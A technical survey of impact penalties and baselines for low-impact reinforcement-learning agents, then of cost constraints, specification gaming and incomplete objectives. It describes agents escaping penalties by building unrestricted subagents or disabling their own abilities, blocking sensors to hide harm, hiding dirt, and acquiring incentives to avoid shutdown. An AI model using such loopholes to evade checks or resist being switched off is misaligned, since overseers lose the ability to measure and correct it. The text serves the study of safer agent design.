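Turner and colleagues tested the idea by changing one design choice at a time in their attainable utility penalty. The agents had random auxiliary goals and could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their grid. In a world called Offset, an agent earned 1 point for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and failed if it then put the vase back. In two other worlds, the test was whether the agent would disable an off switch in one and keep a pallet from reaching a person in the other.

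| Baseline and changes counted | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the off switch working | Lets the pallet through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | yes | no | yes |
| Inaction, all changes | no | yes | yes |
| Starting state, all changes | yes | no | no |

Only the combination in the first row passed all three tests. The third row shows one side of the inaction baseline's dilemma, since counting all changes protected the off switch but lost the vase. Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and discounting, counting only losses, and it failed on both the vase and the switch. They expected it to pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted all changes. An agent with no impact penalty also left the vase safe, which confirms that the penalty caused the offsetting.

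The starting-state result for the off switch differs from Krakovna and colleagues' result, so that entry probably depends on implementation details. The two groups agree on offsetting. However, the tests are tiny, and an agent with a perfect model knows exactly what would have happened if it had done nothing.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* still uses this design, comparing each action with a fixed baseline action taken in the same state. It adds a way to adjust the penalty's weight while the system runs, in order to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

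Lindner and colleagues write that the stepwise baseline removes all incentives to offset. That includes useful ones, such as the incentive to shut a front door after going through it. For unwanted offsetting, the claim is too strong, because an agent can arrange the undoing in advance. For example, a machine could lift the vase off the belt at the press of a button and set it back a moment later. Pressing the button earns the 50 points. If the penalty compares outcomes far enough ahead, the vase is broken whether or not the agent pressed the button, so pressing it incurs a smaller penalty than saving the vase for good. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the undoing because the agent takes no separate action to do it. The penalty might still deter the agent from building the machine, since owning one changes what the agent can do.

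### Comparing whole plans

In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe a similar approach that they call the future inaction baseline. The comparison world is one in which the agent does nothing from now on. Like the stepwise baseline, it branches off from the present state, but the comparison extends over τ steps. To judge an action, the designer compares a future in which the agent takes the action and then stays idle with one in which it is idle throughout.

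The result depends on whether the agent chooses one action at a time or a whole plan. Suppose it chooses a plan for the next τ steps, and the penalty compares the outcome of that plan with τ steps of doing nothing. Naiff and Goel point out that this is an inaction baseline that begins now and lasts τ steps, so the agent can again benefit from offsetting within that period. In the vase example, suppose the penalty compares only the states at the end of a 20-step plan. A plan to lift the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back ends with a broken vase, as doing nothing would, so it incurs no penalty. A plan that leaves the vase safe incurs a penalty of βd. A designer who wants to keep the benefit of the stepwise baseline must therefore penalize each action within the plan separately.

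They worry more about agents that reverse old changes than about offsetting over a short period, which they do not think is always bad. Other people may have made decisions that rely on a change before the agent undoes it. If a robot moved a bookcase last year, residents may since have put a desk where it used to stand. An inaction baseline that starts on the day the robot was switched on still gives the robot a reason to return the bookcase, and does not account for the harm this does. The problem also arises if the designer adds the penalty late, because the agent has an incentive to reverse whatever it did before.

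### Agents that build other agents

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because doing nothing incurs no penalty and because the agent's past actions become part of the default. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can use both features to escape the penalty by building a subagent. In the main example, a robot on a grid earns its task reward when any robot reaches a blue button, and its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red one. The robot assembles a second robot from nearby parts, programs it to wait two turns and then act without restriction, and switches it on. None of these steps affects how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so none is penalized. The first robot then does nothing, which always has zero penalty, while the second is free to pursue the task.

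Readers of an earlier post by Armstrong, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this works only if the penalty looks a single step ahead. If the designer compares longer futures in which the agent does nothing, the subagent is at work in one and absent from the other. The designer can then choose auxiliary jobs that the subagent's activity would complete, so creating it incurs a penalty. Armstrong answered that this would require a general definition of a subagent, which may be impossible, and that building one would also have to incur a larger penalty than doing the task directly. The reply to the first point was that the designer only has to recognise the state before the subagent existed, because any other state would trigger the penalty. The second point is harder to answer, since an agent that must do something useful will incur some penalty anyway and only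 needs to find the method with the smallest penalty.

Longer comparisons do restrict the subagent, but less than the penalty was meant to restrict the agent. Attainable utility is supposed to stop an agent from gaining the power to do certain things. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains that a subagent can gain that power as long as it does not use it in ways that affect the penalty. The agent may not need a second machine. In one variant, it disables its own ability to turn while walking, so that it can pass close to the red button without being able to reach it. Armstrong worked out these cases by hand on small grids and did not train an agent to find them, so they show that the loophole exists but not how readily a learning system would discover it.

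Some impact measures track the state of the world, such as air pressure in a given city, instead of the agent's own abilities. These measures do not depend on which machine caused a change. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that a subagent gains nothing under such a measure with the inaction baseline, but escapes the measure completely with a one-step stepwise baseline. Returning to the inaction baseline to prevent this also brings back the incentive to break the vase.

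## Handling delayed effects when some undoing is wanted

The stepwise inaction baseline keeps an agent from breaking the vase it has just saved, because the comparison world includes everything the agent did before its last action, along with any harm those earlier actions set in motion. Suppose a robot pushes a vase off a balcony, and the vase takes two steps to hit the street. Right after the push, the vase is still whole in both the actual world and the comparison world. Two steps later it is broken in both, because the comparison world now includes the push. A penalty that only compares whether the vase is whole therefore never penalizes the robot for breaking it.

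### Inaction rollouts

The usual solution is to compare inaction rollouts, which are the sequences of states that follow if the agent does nothing from some state onwards. The designer uses a model of the environment to compute one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline state. After the push, the vase breaks in the actual state's rollout but stays on the balcony in the baseline's, so the robot is penalised for the breakage when it pushes.

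In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues gave a formula for this. Let V(s) be whatever the deviation measure compares, such as how easily the agent can reach some other state from s. Let sₖ be the state that follows s after k steps of doing nothing. The rollout value of s is

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

The weights add up to 1, so this is an average over future steps, with earlier steps counting for more. The penalty then uses RV(s′) − RV(s) instead of V(s′) − V(s).

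For the vase on the balcony, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken. If the robot leaves the vase alone, V stays at 1, so RV is 1. After the push, V is 1 for two steps and 0 from then on, so RV is (1 − γ)(1 + γ), or 1 − γ². The loss is γ², which is about 0.98 with γ = 0.99. In general, a breakage n steps away counts as γⁿ, which is about 0.37 at 100 steps and almost zero at 1,000. Turner and colleagues used a simpler version that compares the two rollouts at a single later moment, which misses any harm after that moment.

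Some measures need rollouts less than others. Nobody can catch the vase once it is in the air, so a reachability measure registers the loss immediately. But if the robot puts the vase on a conveyor belt, it can still remove the vase, so every state with an intact vase remains reachable. Without a rollout, the robot receives no penalty for leaving the vase there to break.

Rollouts are only as accurate as the model that produces them, and the gridworld agents had a perfect model of what happens when they do nothing. In many real environments, small disturbances grow until almost any action leads to a different future. Lindner and colleagues warn that a penalty on such differences either stops the agent from acting or, if the designer weakens it, fails to prevent real harm. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes rather than two particular futures, and averaging over disturbances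 that the agent did not cause. As of 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

### The door and the red light

With rollouts, the agent is penalized for delayed harm once, when it takes the action that would lead to the harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives two examples in which the agent then has no reason to prevent the harm.

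In one example, a robot must open the front door to go to a shop. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* adds a vase, which the wind will knock over if the door stays open. Let D be the penalty for the difference between a future with a whole vase and one with a broken vase, and ignore all other differences. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot receives the following penalties.

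| Robot's move | Vase if the robot then does nothing | Vase if it skips the move | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | breaks | stays whole | D |
| Walks on and leaves the door open | breaks | breaks | 0 |
| Shuts the door before walking on | stays whole | breaks | 0 if only losses count, D if all changes count |

The robot gets a penalty of D for opening the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Shutting it never lowers the total penalty, and doubles it if the measure counts all changes, so the robot leaves the door open if shutting it takes any effort.

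The inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the robot is still indoors, the door is shut and the vase is whole. The robot therefore receives a penalty at every step after the wind breaks the vase, and it can avoid this by shutting the door. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring from the start of the episode. They analysed the example on paper and did not train an agent on it.

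In the other example, a car is rewarded for driving along a straight road from A to B. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless it does something else. A pedestrian is crossing at a red light along the way. When the car accelerates, it receives a penalty P because it hits the pedestrian in the rollout. As it approaches the light, doing nothing means driving on, so hitting the pedestrian is now the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and is probably penalized.

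Suppose that reaching B is worth 1 and that stopping and starting again adds b to the penalty, where b is zero or more. Ignoring discounting, the returns are

stay parked: 0

drive through the red light: 1 − βP

brake, wait and drive on: 1 − βP − βb

Braking never scores higher than driving through, whatever the value of β. If the designer raises β until βP exceeds 1, the car stays parked. But with the inaction baseline, the car is parked at A in the comparison world and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake.

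In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong objected that the agent needs to know what it is affecting, because killing a pedestrian is bad while making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo both effects, and that the deviation measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight. A measure of lost options would do this, since killing a person removes more options than startling a pigeon. Separating the two roles is sensible, but it works only if the harm reduces the agent's own options. Alexander Turner pointed out in the same discussion that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would not affect the agent's options.

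### Which effects the agent should undo

A designer faces a trade-off. If the penalty covers only the latest action, the agent has no reason to put the saved vase back on the belt, but also no reason to shut the door. If the penalty covers everything since the start, the agent has a reason to do both. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off but encourages the agent to interfere with other people.

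Under Krakovna's rule, an agent should undo an effect unless the effect is part of the task's objective. The robot opens the door only to get to the shop, so it should shut the door afterwards. The purpose of taking the vase off the belt is to keep it whole, so the agent should not put it back. The penalty formula cannot distinguish these cases because it contains no information about the task's purpose.

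One combination from the Vase test would handle both cases without that information. It pairs the inaction baseline with a measure that ignores gains and how long a state takes to reach. This combination penalizes a vase broken by the wind but not a saved vase, so the agent would shut the door and leave the saved vase alone. But because the measure ignores reversible changes, the agent would have no reason to shut the door if leaving it open only let the house get cold.

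Naiff and Goel suggest another compromise, an inaction baseline that covers only a short period. This might be better than either extreme, since the robot could shut the door on its way out without also trying to reverse changes from long ago. But the agent could still put a saved vase back on the belt within the period, and harm that appears after the period ends goes unpenalized.

### Putting the distinction into the task reward

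Krakovna would use the inaction baseline and change the task reward so that the agent earns it in every state where the task is complete. The agent then loses reward if it undoes the task. A designer cannot list everything the agent should leave alone, but it seems fair to expect the reward to cover the effects that belong to the task, because they are part of what the agent should do.

In the constructed example with the conveyor belt, the agent earned 50 points once for lifting the vase. The world then differed from the inaction baseline for 18 steps if the agent left the vase safe and for 4 steps if it put it back. Suppose that the agent now earns 1 point for each of those steps instead of the 50. The returns are

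leave the vase safe: 18 · (1 − βd)

put it back: 4 · (1 − βd)

If βd is below 1, leaving the vase safe is best. If it is above 1, both returns are negative and the agent never touches the vase. So no value of β makes it worthwhile to save the vase and then break it.

If the designer cannot write such a reward, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns task reward. Once the agent has collected its 50 points, the baseline restarts with the vase off the belt, so putting the vase back counts as a new deviation. The robot on its way to the shop earns nothing until it arrives, so until then its baseline is still a house with the door shut.

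This works only if rewards are rare and mark the real completion of a task. Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the robot earned one for every metre it walked, the baseline would restart at almost every step, and the robot would again leave the door open. The method still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the robot could reach the shop before the wind reached the vase, and the breakage would become part of the new baseline.

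Measuring from the start is also harder in practice. The stepwise baseline depends only on the previous state, but the inaction baseline also depends on how many steps have passed, which standard training methods do not track. The designer could instead pick one comparison state at random from the inaction rollout, or apply a single penalty at the start based on the difference between a rollout of the agent's policy and a rollout of doing nothing. The first option requires only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, while the second requires a complete model of the environment.

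### Three objections

Lindner and colleagues argue that rewarding completed states creates new problems. The states that follow completion can also have side effects, and a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing the task may also be large enough to make it ignore those side effects. Suppose a household robot earns reward for every step in which the box is in the kitchen, and the box starts leaking onto the floor. The reward that keeps the robot from carrying the box back to the hall also gives it a reason to leave the leaking box where it is.

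Many tasks also never finish. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the rate of production. There is no finished state to reward, and restarting the baseline does not help either, because the constant reward would restart it at every step. This objection is the hardest to design around, since both repairs depend on identifying when the task is done.

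The last objection is that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent that earns a point per step loses all its remaining points if someone switches it off, which isn't a concern for an agent that has already collected its 50 points. A penalty that counts all changes discourages the agent from disabling its off switch, but the penalty now has to outweigh the remaining points as well.

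Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem needs a new baseline and sketch one. Given a causal graph of the agent and its environment, the designer would find the effects that follow from the goal state and penalize the agent for interfering with them, while leaving it free to undo anything else. The agent would be penalized for breaking the vase, because the vase being whole follows from taking it off the belt, but it could close the door, because the door being open does not follow from being at the shop. The sketch resembles the causal proposal in Taylor et al. and has the same weakness, since some effects that follow from the goal are unwanted. It also applies only to tasks with a goal state, and Lindner and colleagues did not test it.

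### Paying to restrict later choices

An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that its examples show that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent in this way. Suppose the car could fit itself with an automatic brake before setting off. The rollout after accelerating would then end with the car stopped at the red light, so the car would no longer incur a penalty of βP for setting off. It would therefore give up as much as βP in reward to get the automatic brake, even though it already has an ordinary brake, which it would not use.

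In this case the restriction protects the pedestrian, but an agent can use the same trick to escape a penalty. In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid is penalised for changing how quickly it could reach a red button. It blocks itself from moving south, towards the button, for a number of turns, and can then walk straight to its goal without further penalty. The block does not hinder the robot, which never intended to go to the button, but it changes what the robot could have done, and that is what attainable utility measures. Switching to the inaction baseline does not prevent this, because the robot's current abilities still enter the comparison.

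The inconsistency is arguably only a matter of description. If the automatic brake is part of the state of the world, the stepwise penalty is an ordinary reward that depends on the previous and current states, and the agent's preferences never change. The agent would fit the brake under either description, so a designer has to expect the same behaviour.

Inconsistency also limits another proposal. Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts because the agent cannot follow up on its action. A robot that jumps, for instance, cannot prepare for its landing. They suggest that the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead. Opening the door would then incur no penalty as long as the policy was to shut it. But once the robot is outside, the open door is part of the baseline, and leaving it open incurs no further penalty. If the robot chooses afresh at every step and shutting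 the door takes effort, it will leave the door open. The proposal would work only if the robot committed to shutting the door at the time it opened it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All of these rollouts rely on an idle agent being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Measuring from the start helps if the car was parked then, but if the system takes over from a human driver at speed, the inaction baseline also includes a crash.

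Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues think it should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because it is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. Their view makes sense for an agent that has not yet acted, but it is much less convincing for a car that is moving because the agent accelerated, since a crash would then be partly the agent's doing.

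One remedy is to replace doing nothing with a better default, such as following the road. Turner suggested in the comments on Krakovna's post that a designer could train a "dumber" policy to use in place of inaction. A default driver that stops at red lights would also solve the earlier example. The rollout after accelerating would end safely, and driving through the light would incur its own penalty as a departure from the default. But the designer would first have to teach the default driver about red lights, and impact penalties were meant to make such specification unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to define a good default that does not depend on the task.

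Another commenter suggested comparing both possible outcomes with the current state, so that killing the pedestrian would count as a larger change than braking. Turner liked the idea but expected it to give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because switching off a running agent would also count as a large change.

### Baselines since 2025

No baseline from 2025 or 2026 appears to separate wanted from unwanted offsetting. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses the stepwise baseline, which removes both kinds. In November 2026, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* still described the field's typical baseline as a world in which the agent does nothing. It also mentions a 2021 proposal by Kosoy that measures performance, rather than impact, against an agent that always hands its decisions to a human.

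*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces inaction with a safer reference action, which the designer can fix in advance or take from a baseline policy. It subtracts a penalty for the rate at which an action causes harm compared with that reference. This could help with the moving car. But the method compares two actions at one moment, so it does not account for whether an earlier effect was a means or an end.

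*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging software agents for risk as an insurer would. Each action has a safe default that a contract fixes beforehand. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposed change. The charge is based on how much riskier the action is than its default, assuming the same fixed policy takes over after either one. It never falls below zero, so an agent earns no credit for reducing risk. In the door example, this scheme would charge the robot the same amount for opening the door whatever the robot did next, and would refund nothing for shutting it.

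## Writing a cost signal that covers the harm

A cost limit avoids the problems of choosing a baseline, but an agent can keep the cost signal low in three ways while the harm continues.

An agent can exploit a loophole in how the cost is defined. Suppose a household robot's cost limit allows two steps of contact with fragile things. Moving a vase gently takes three steps of contact, while knocking it over takes only one, so the limit allows the robot to smash the vase but not to move it carefully.

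The robot can also interfere with the sensor. If a camera detects when the robot touches something, the robot can block the camera's view with the box it is carrying and break the vase behind the box. The cost definition still covers the breakage, but the recorded cost is zero.

Or it can move the harm into a variable that no cost measures. Suppose there is an eleven-step route across a flower bed, in addition to the ten-step route through the vase and the twelve-step route around it. With no limit, the robot takes the shortest route and breaks the vase. If the designer forbids touching fragile objects, the robot tramples the flowers, which it would otherwise have left alone.

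### Gaps in standard cost signals

In their Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues put one limit on all kinds of harm. Any step with an unsafe interaction costs 1, however many it contains, so a robot that is already inside a danger zone can hit a vase in the same step at no extra cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark that revises Safety Gym, criticises this design for ignoring how fast the vase moves when the robot hits it and for losing information when several violations happen at once. Some objects carry no cost, such as a vase in the easier constrained version of the navigation task and a pillar in the easier constrained version of the pushing task, so the robot may hit them freely.

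Finding these gaps in the definition is weaker evidence than observing an agent that has learned to exploit them. But better training would not close them. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that methods such as constrained policy optimization assume the designer has specified the constraints correctly.

Hand-written costs are still mostly yes-or-no checks. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) uses them for speed, for contact between a restricted limb and the ground, and for leaving a permitted area, although some of its other costs grow with the size of the violation. With a yes-or-no speed check, going slightly over the limit incurs the same cost as going at twice the limit. An agent whose cost budget allows two steps over the limit therefore has no reason to limit its speed during those steps.

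A single limit on total cost also hides which harm the agent is causing. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) set a separate limit for each kind of harm in Safety Gym tasks. In a task where a simulated car pushes a box, relaxing only the limit on danger zones gave a cost of 7.86 for danger zones and 1.03 for hitting pillars. Relaxing only the pillar limit gave 1.40 for danger zones and 5.23 for pillars. The total costs are fairly similar, at about 8.9 and 6.6, but the first policy's cost comes mostly from danger zones and the second's mostly from pillars. Separate limits let the designer choose between these policies.

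The designer must also decide how to combine costs over time. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes an agent trained to provoke dangerous situations around a mobile robot to expose the robot's weaknesses. When its reward was the sum of the risk at each step, the agent learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly instead of collisions. Ending such episodes early reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the researchers scored each episode by its riskiest step, they found no further cases. This isn't cost gaming, because the agent was meant to raise risk, but a cost limit involves the same choice. With a limit on the sum, one serious accident can count the same as many small bumps, while with a limit on the maximum, the number of bumps makes no difference.

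### Measures that optimisers have beaten

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects firsthand and published accounts of learning systems that met a measure in unexpected ways. None of the three cases below involved a cost limit, but a designer could have used any of their measures in one.

In one case, a simulated robot was learning to grasp objects, and people judged its success by watching on a screen. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

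In another, researchers wanted a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of walking, which they classified by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that zero contact was impossible. Once they removed a rule that ended the episode when the robot fell, it lay down and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping both feet in the air almost all the time. A cost for foot contact, meant to make a robot tread lightly, would have been close to zero for this gait.

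In the third case, an evolutionary algorithm had to configure a physical circuit to produce a steady 25 kilohertz signal without the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. The best-scoring circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were unstable, but they stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds when the researchers sampled the output. Similarly, a cost signal that samples the harm only briefly can miss harm that occurs at other times.

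### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small world where a designer can measure the effect of a cost signal exactly. A cleaning robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a bin. It can vacuum up only one unit of dirt at a time and must empty itself at the bin before picking up another. Hiding dirt is easier, because the robot only has to stand on the cell and put down a rug.

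A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean. The count starts at 20, since it leaves out the bin and the four dirty cells, and it can rise to 24. It goes up by 1 whether the robot covers dirt or picks it up. The true reward, which the robot never sees, is 1 for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin. Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it stood on and reached a sensor count of 24 with a true reward of 0 every time. The other always delivered the dirt and averaged a sensor count of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6. A designer could therefore hardly distinguish the two policies by their sensor counts.

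Osei then trained a neural network with a form of Q-learning to raise the sensor count in episodes of 40 steps. A second agent had the same task but also paid for this cost signal:

cost at step t = 1 if the robot covers dirt at t, plus 1 if t is the last step and the robot is still carrying dirt

Its training reward at each step was the rise in the sensor count minus 2 × cost. Covering dirt now adds 1 through the sensor count and subtracts 2 through the cost, so it lowers the reward by 1. Both agents also received a small reward for approaching the next dirty cell or the bin, in a form that does not change which policy is best. The final policies gave these results.

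| | Without the cost | With the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Cover actions | 2 | 0 |
| True reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

The second agent stopped using rugs and delivered two units, but it had a cost of 1. Since it covered nothing, this cost must come from the last step, so it must have picked up a third unit and never delivered it, while the fourth stayed on the floor. Osei still describes this policy as free of abandoned dirt and attributes the two undelivered units to inefficient navigation.

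Navigation may be part of the explanation, but discounting also weakens the penalty for undelivered dirt. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after the robot picks up the dirt is worth only about 0.98 at pickup. The robot gains 1 from the sensor immediately, so picking up dirt early and carrying it until the end is slightly better than leaving it on the floor. The network's input also doesn't include the time, so the agent cannot tell when the episode is about to end.

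### An exact account of the gap

The most interesting part of Osei's paper is an identity. Let proxy be the rise in the sensor count over an episode, and let true and cost be the totals of the true reward and the cost signal. Then, for every policy,

proxy = true + cost

To prove this, we consider what can happen to each unit of dirt.

| Fate of the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
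| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Still in the robot at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never touched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the proxy equals the sum of the other two columns, so the same is true of the totals over all the dirt. Because the robot can carry only one unit, a last-step cost of 1 is always enough. Osei's proof leaves out untouched dirt, but this doesn't affect the result because untouched dirt adds zero to every column.

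For the agent trained with the cost, the identity gives 3 = 2 + 1. For the other agent, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, but the sensor count rose by 3, from 20 to a final count of 23. If that agent was also carrying a unit at the end, its proxy and its cost should both be 3, and the identity would still hold.

The identity would turn a strict cost limit into a guarantee. If the environment stops the agent from ever incurring a cost above K, then in every episode

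true ≥ proxy − K

With K = 0, the agent could raise the sensor count only by delivering dirt. Osei did not test a strict limit. The Lagrange multiplier stayed fixed at 2 in the experiments, so the agent was penalized for cost but had no limit to meet.

The identity also shows how much the designer had to know, because subtracting the cost from the proxy gives the true reward exactly. Osei stresses that the agent never receives the true reward in training, but the cost signal supplies the information that the sensor lacks. Designers usually use a proxy because they can't measure what they want, but a designer who can write such a cost can already measure it.

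The drop from two cover actions to none is also weaker evidence for the cost signal than it seems. Osei trained and tested both agents on one fixed layout, and wrote the cost after building the exploits into the world. The agent with the cost also learned from 20 episodes of honest cleaning, which made up half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the agent without the cost, so the penalty was apparently not enough to teach the robot to deliver dirt.

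### An exploit missing from the list

Suppose the robot can also push dirt under a cupboard at the edge of the room, where the sensor has no cell to count. This adds a row to the table with a proxy of 1, a true reward of 0 and a cost of 0. If the robot does this to u units, the identity becomes

proxy = true + cost + u

A robot that pushes all four units under the cupboard has a proxy of 4 and a cost of 0. With K = 0, the guarantee implies a true reward of at least 4, but it is actually 0. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on every unit of dirt having exactly one of the listed fates, and does not settle when other environments have such an identity.

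Before the designer added the cost, the robot could cover dirt where it lay, so it had little reason to push the dirt elsewhere. Now that covering loses 1 overall, pushing the dirt under the cupboard is the easiest way to earn the sensor's reward. A stricter limit on the listed exploits does not prevent this. The designer's records also show a high sensor count and no cost, so the robot looks like an ideal cleaner.

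A learned cost can have the same gap. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example in which a cost model misses an unsafe event. The multiplier grows without bound, but the policy stays unsafe because the multiplier times a predicted cost of zero is still zero.

### What happens to the things nobody mentions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about harm that an objective leaves out. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, but the robot's objective includes only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute, and the robot's objective is continuous and rises with every attribute it includes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The attributes also compete for a shared resource, so a state s is possible only if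 C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and rises with every attribute. The robot keeps improving its objective until it reaches or approaches the best possible value.

Under these assumptions, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's objective is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be final.

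This need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. A second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of utility, the possible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, and an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. The condition is also necessary for this to be true of every incomplete objective.

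Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The person values four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The objective includes only revenue and quality. The following numbers show one possible path, in which no attribute can fall below 0.

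| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. A designer who checked halfway would conclude that the objective worked well.

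The loss is small here because the attributes cannot fall below 0. Without that lower bound, the loss can be unlimited. Suppose two attributes x and y must satisfy x + y ≤ 10, and utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ. At x = y = 5, utility is about −0.06. If the objective mentions only x, the robot keeps lowering y to raise x. Utility falls to about −32 when y reaches −5 and about −1,024 when it reaches −10, while the gain from a larger x is negligible.

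The theorem does not apply directly to a cost limit, because an agent gains nothing by lowering its cost further once it is under the limit. The exchange in the proof still applies, though. A robot that is not allowed to damage the vase to save time can damage the flower bed instead, because protecting either one takes time. If the designer adds a cost for flowers, the robot will look for another way to save time. That way might be harmless, since a real robot has a limited number of routes and not every attribute competes with its task. The theorem assumes that every attribute does compete and that optimisation never stops, so it describes a tendency and cannot predict how much damage a particular robot will do.

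### Keeping the unmentioned things constant

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that limiting impact can solve the problem in their model. Suppose the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and its objective is the person's true utility with those values held fixed. The objective and the true utility then agree in every state the robot can reach, so increasing the objective also increases the person's utility.

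The restriction can also rule out useful changes. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being would stay at 7 each and use 98 of the 100 units of the resource. That leaves 2 units for revenue and quality, and their current values of 1 each are already the best that 2 units allow. Utility would stay at 16 and never reach 20.

People can recover this gain by changing the objective as the robot works. At each stage, the objective should contain the attribute for which a little more of the resource would help most and the one for which it would help least, with everything else held constant. In the example, the robot could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises utility to 18. It could then do the same with well-being and quality, which raises utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure leads to the best possible state if U and C are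 smooth, U is concave and C is convex. The robot must also let people change its objective.

Changing the objective without limiting impact gives a weaker guarantee. In the worst case, the robot destroys a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and works slowly enough, people can keep becoming better off by always including in the objective the attributes that currently matter most.

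These results support combining a cost limit with an impact penalty, since the penalty can cover things the designer forgot to list. But keeping attributes at their starting values means using a starting-state baseline. In the model, only the robot changes the world, so it has nobody to interfere with. In a restaurant, the same rule would make the robot take a diner's lunch to keep it from being eaten. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect that limiting a robot's effects on a large and unknown set of attributes will remain difficult.

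### Learning the constraint from demonstrations

A designer can show the agent someone who behaves well instead of listing what is forbidden. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with two bridges to a goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion is standing on it. The simulator does not include the lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An expert who takes the upper bridge gives up reward for no reason present in the simulator, so the agent can infer that the lower one is forbidden.

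The method assumes that the expert never breaks the hidden rules and chooses among the permitted behaviours with a probability proportional to

exp(β · total reward)

where β measures how consistently the expert chooses high rewards. A neural network estimates whether each action in each state is permitted. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train an agent to maximise reward while almost never doing what the network currently forbids.
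2. Compare the agent's behaviour with the expert's. Adjust the network so that it rates the expert's actions as more permissible and the agent's as less so.

Where the two behave alike, the adjustments cancel. An additional term encourages the network to forbid as little as possible.

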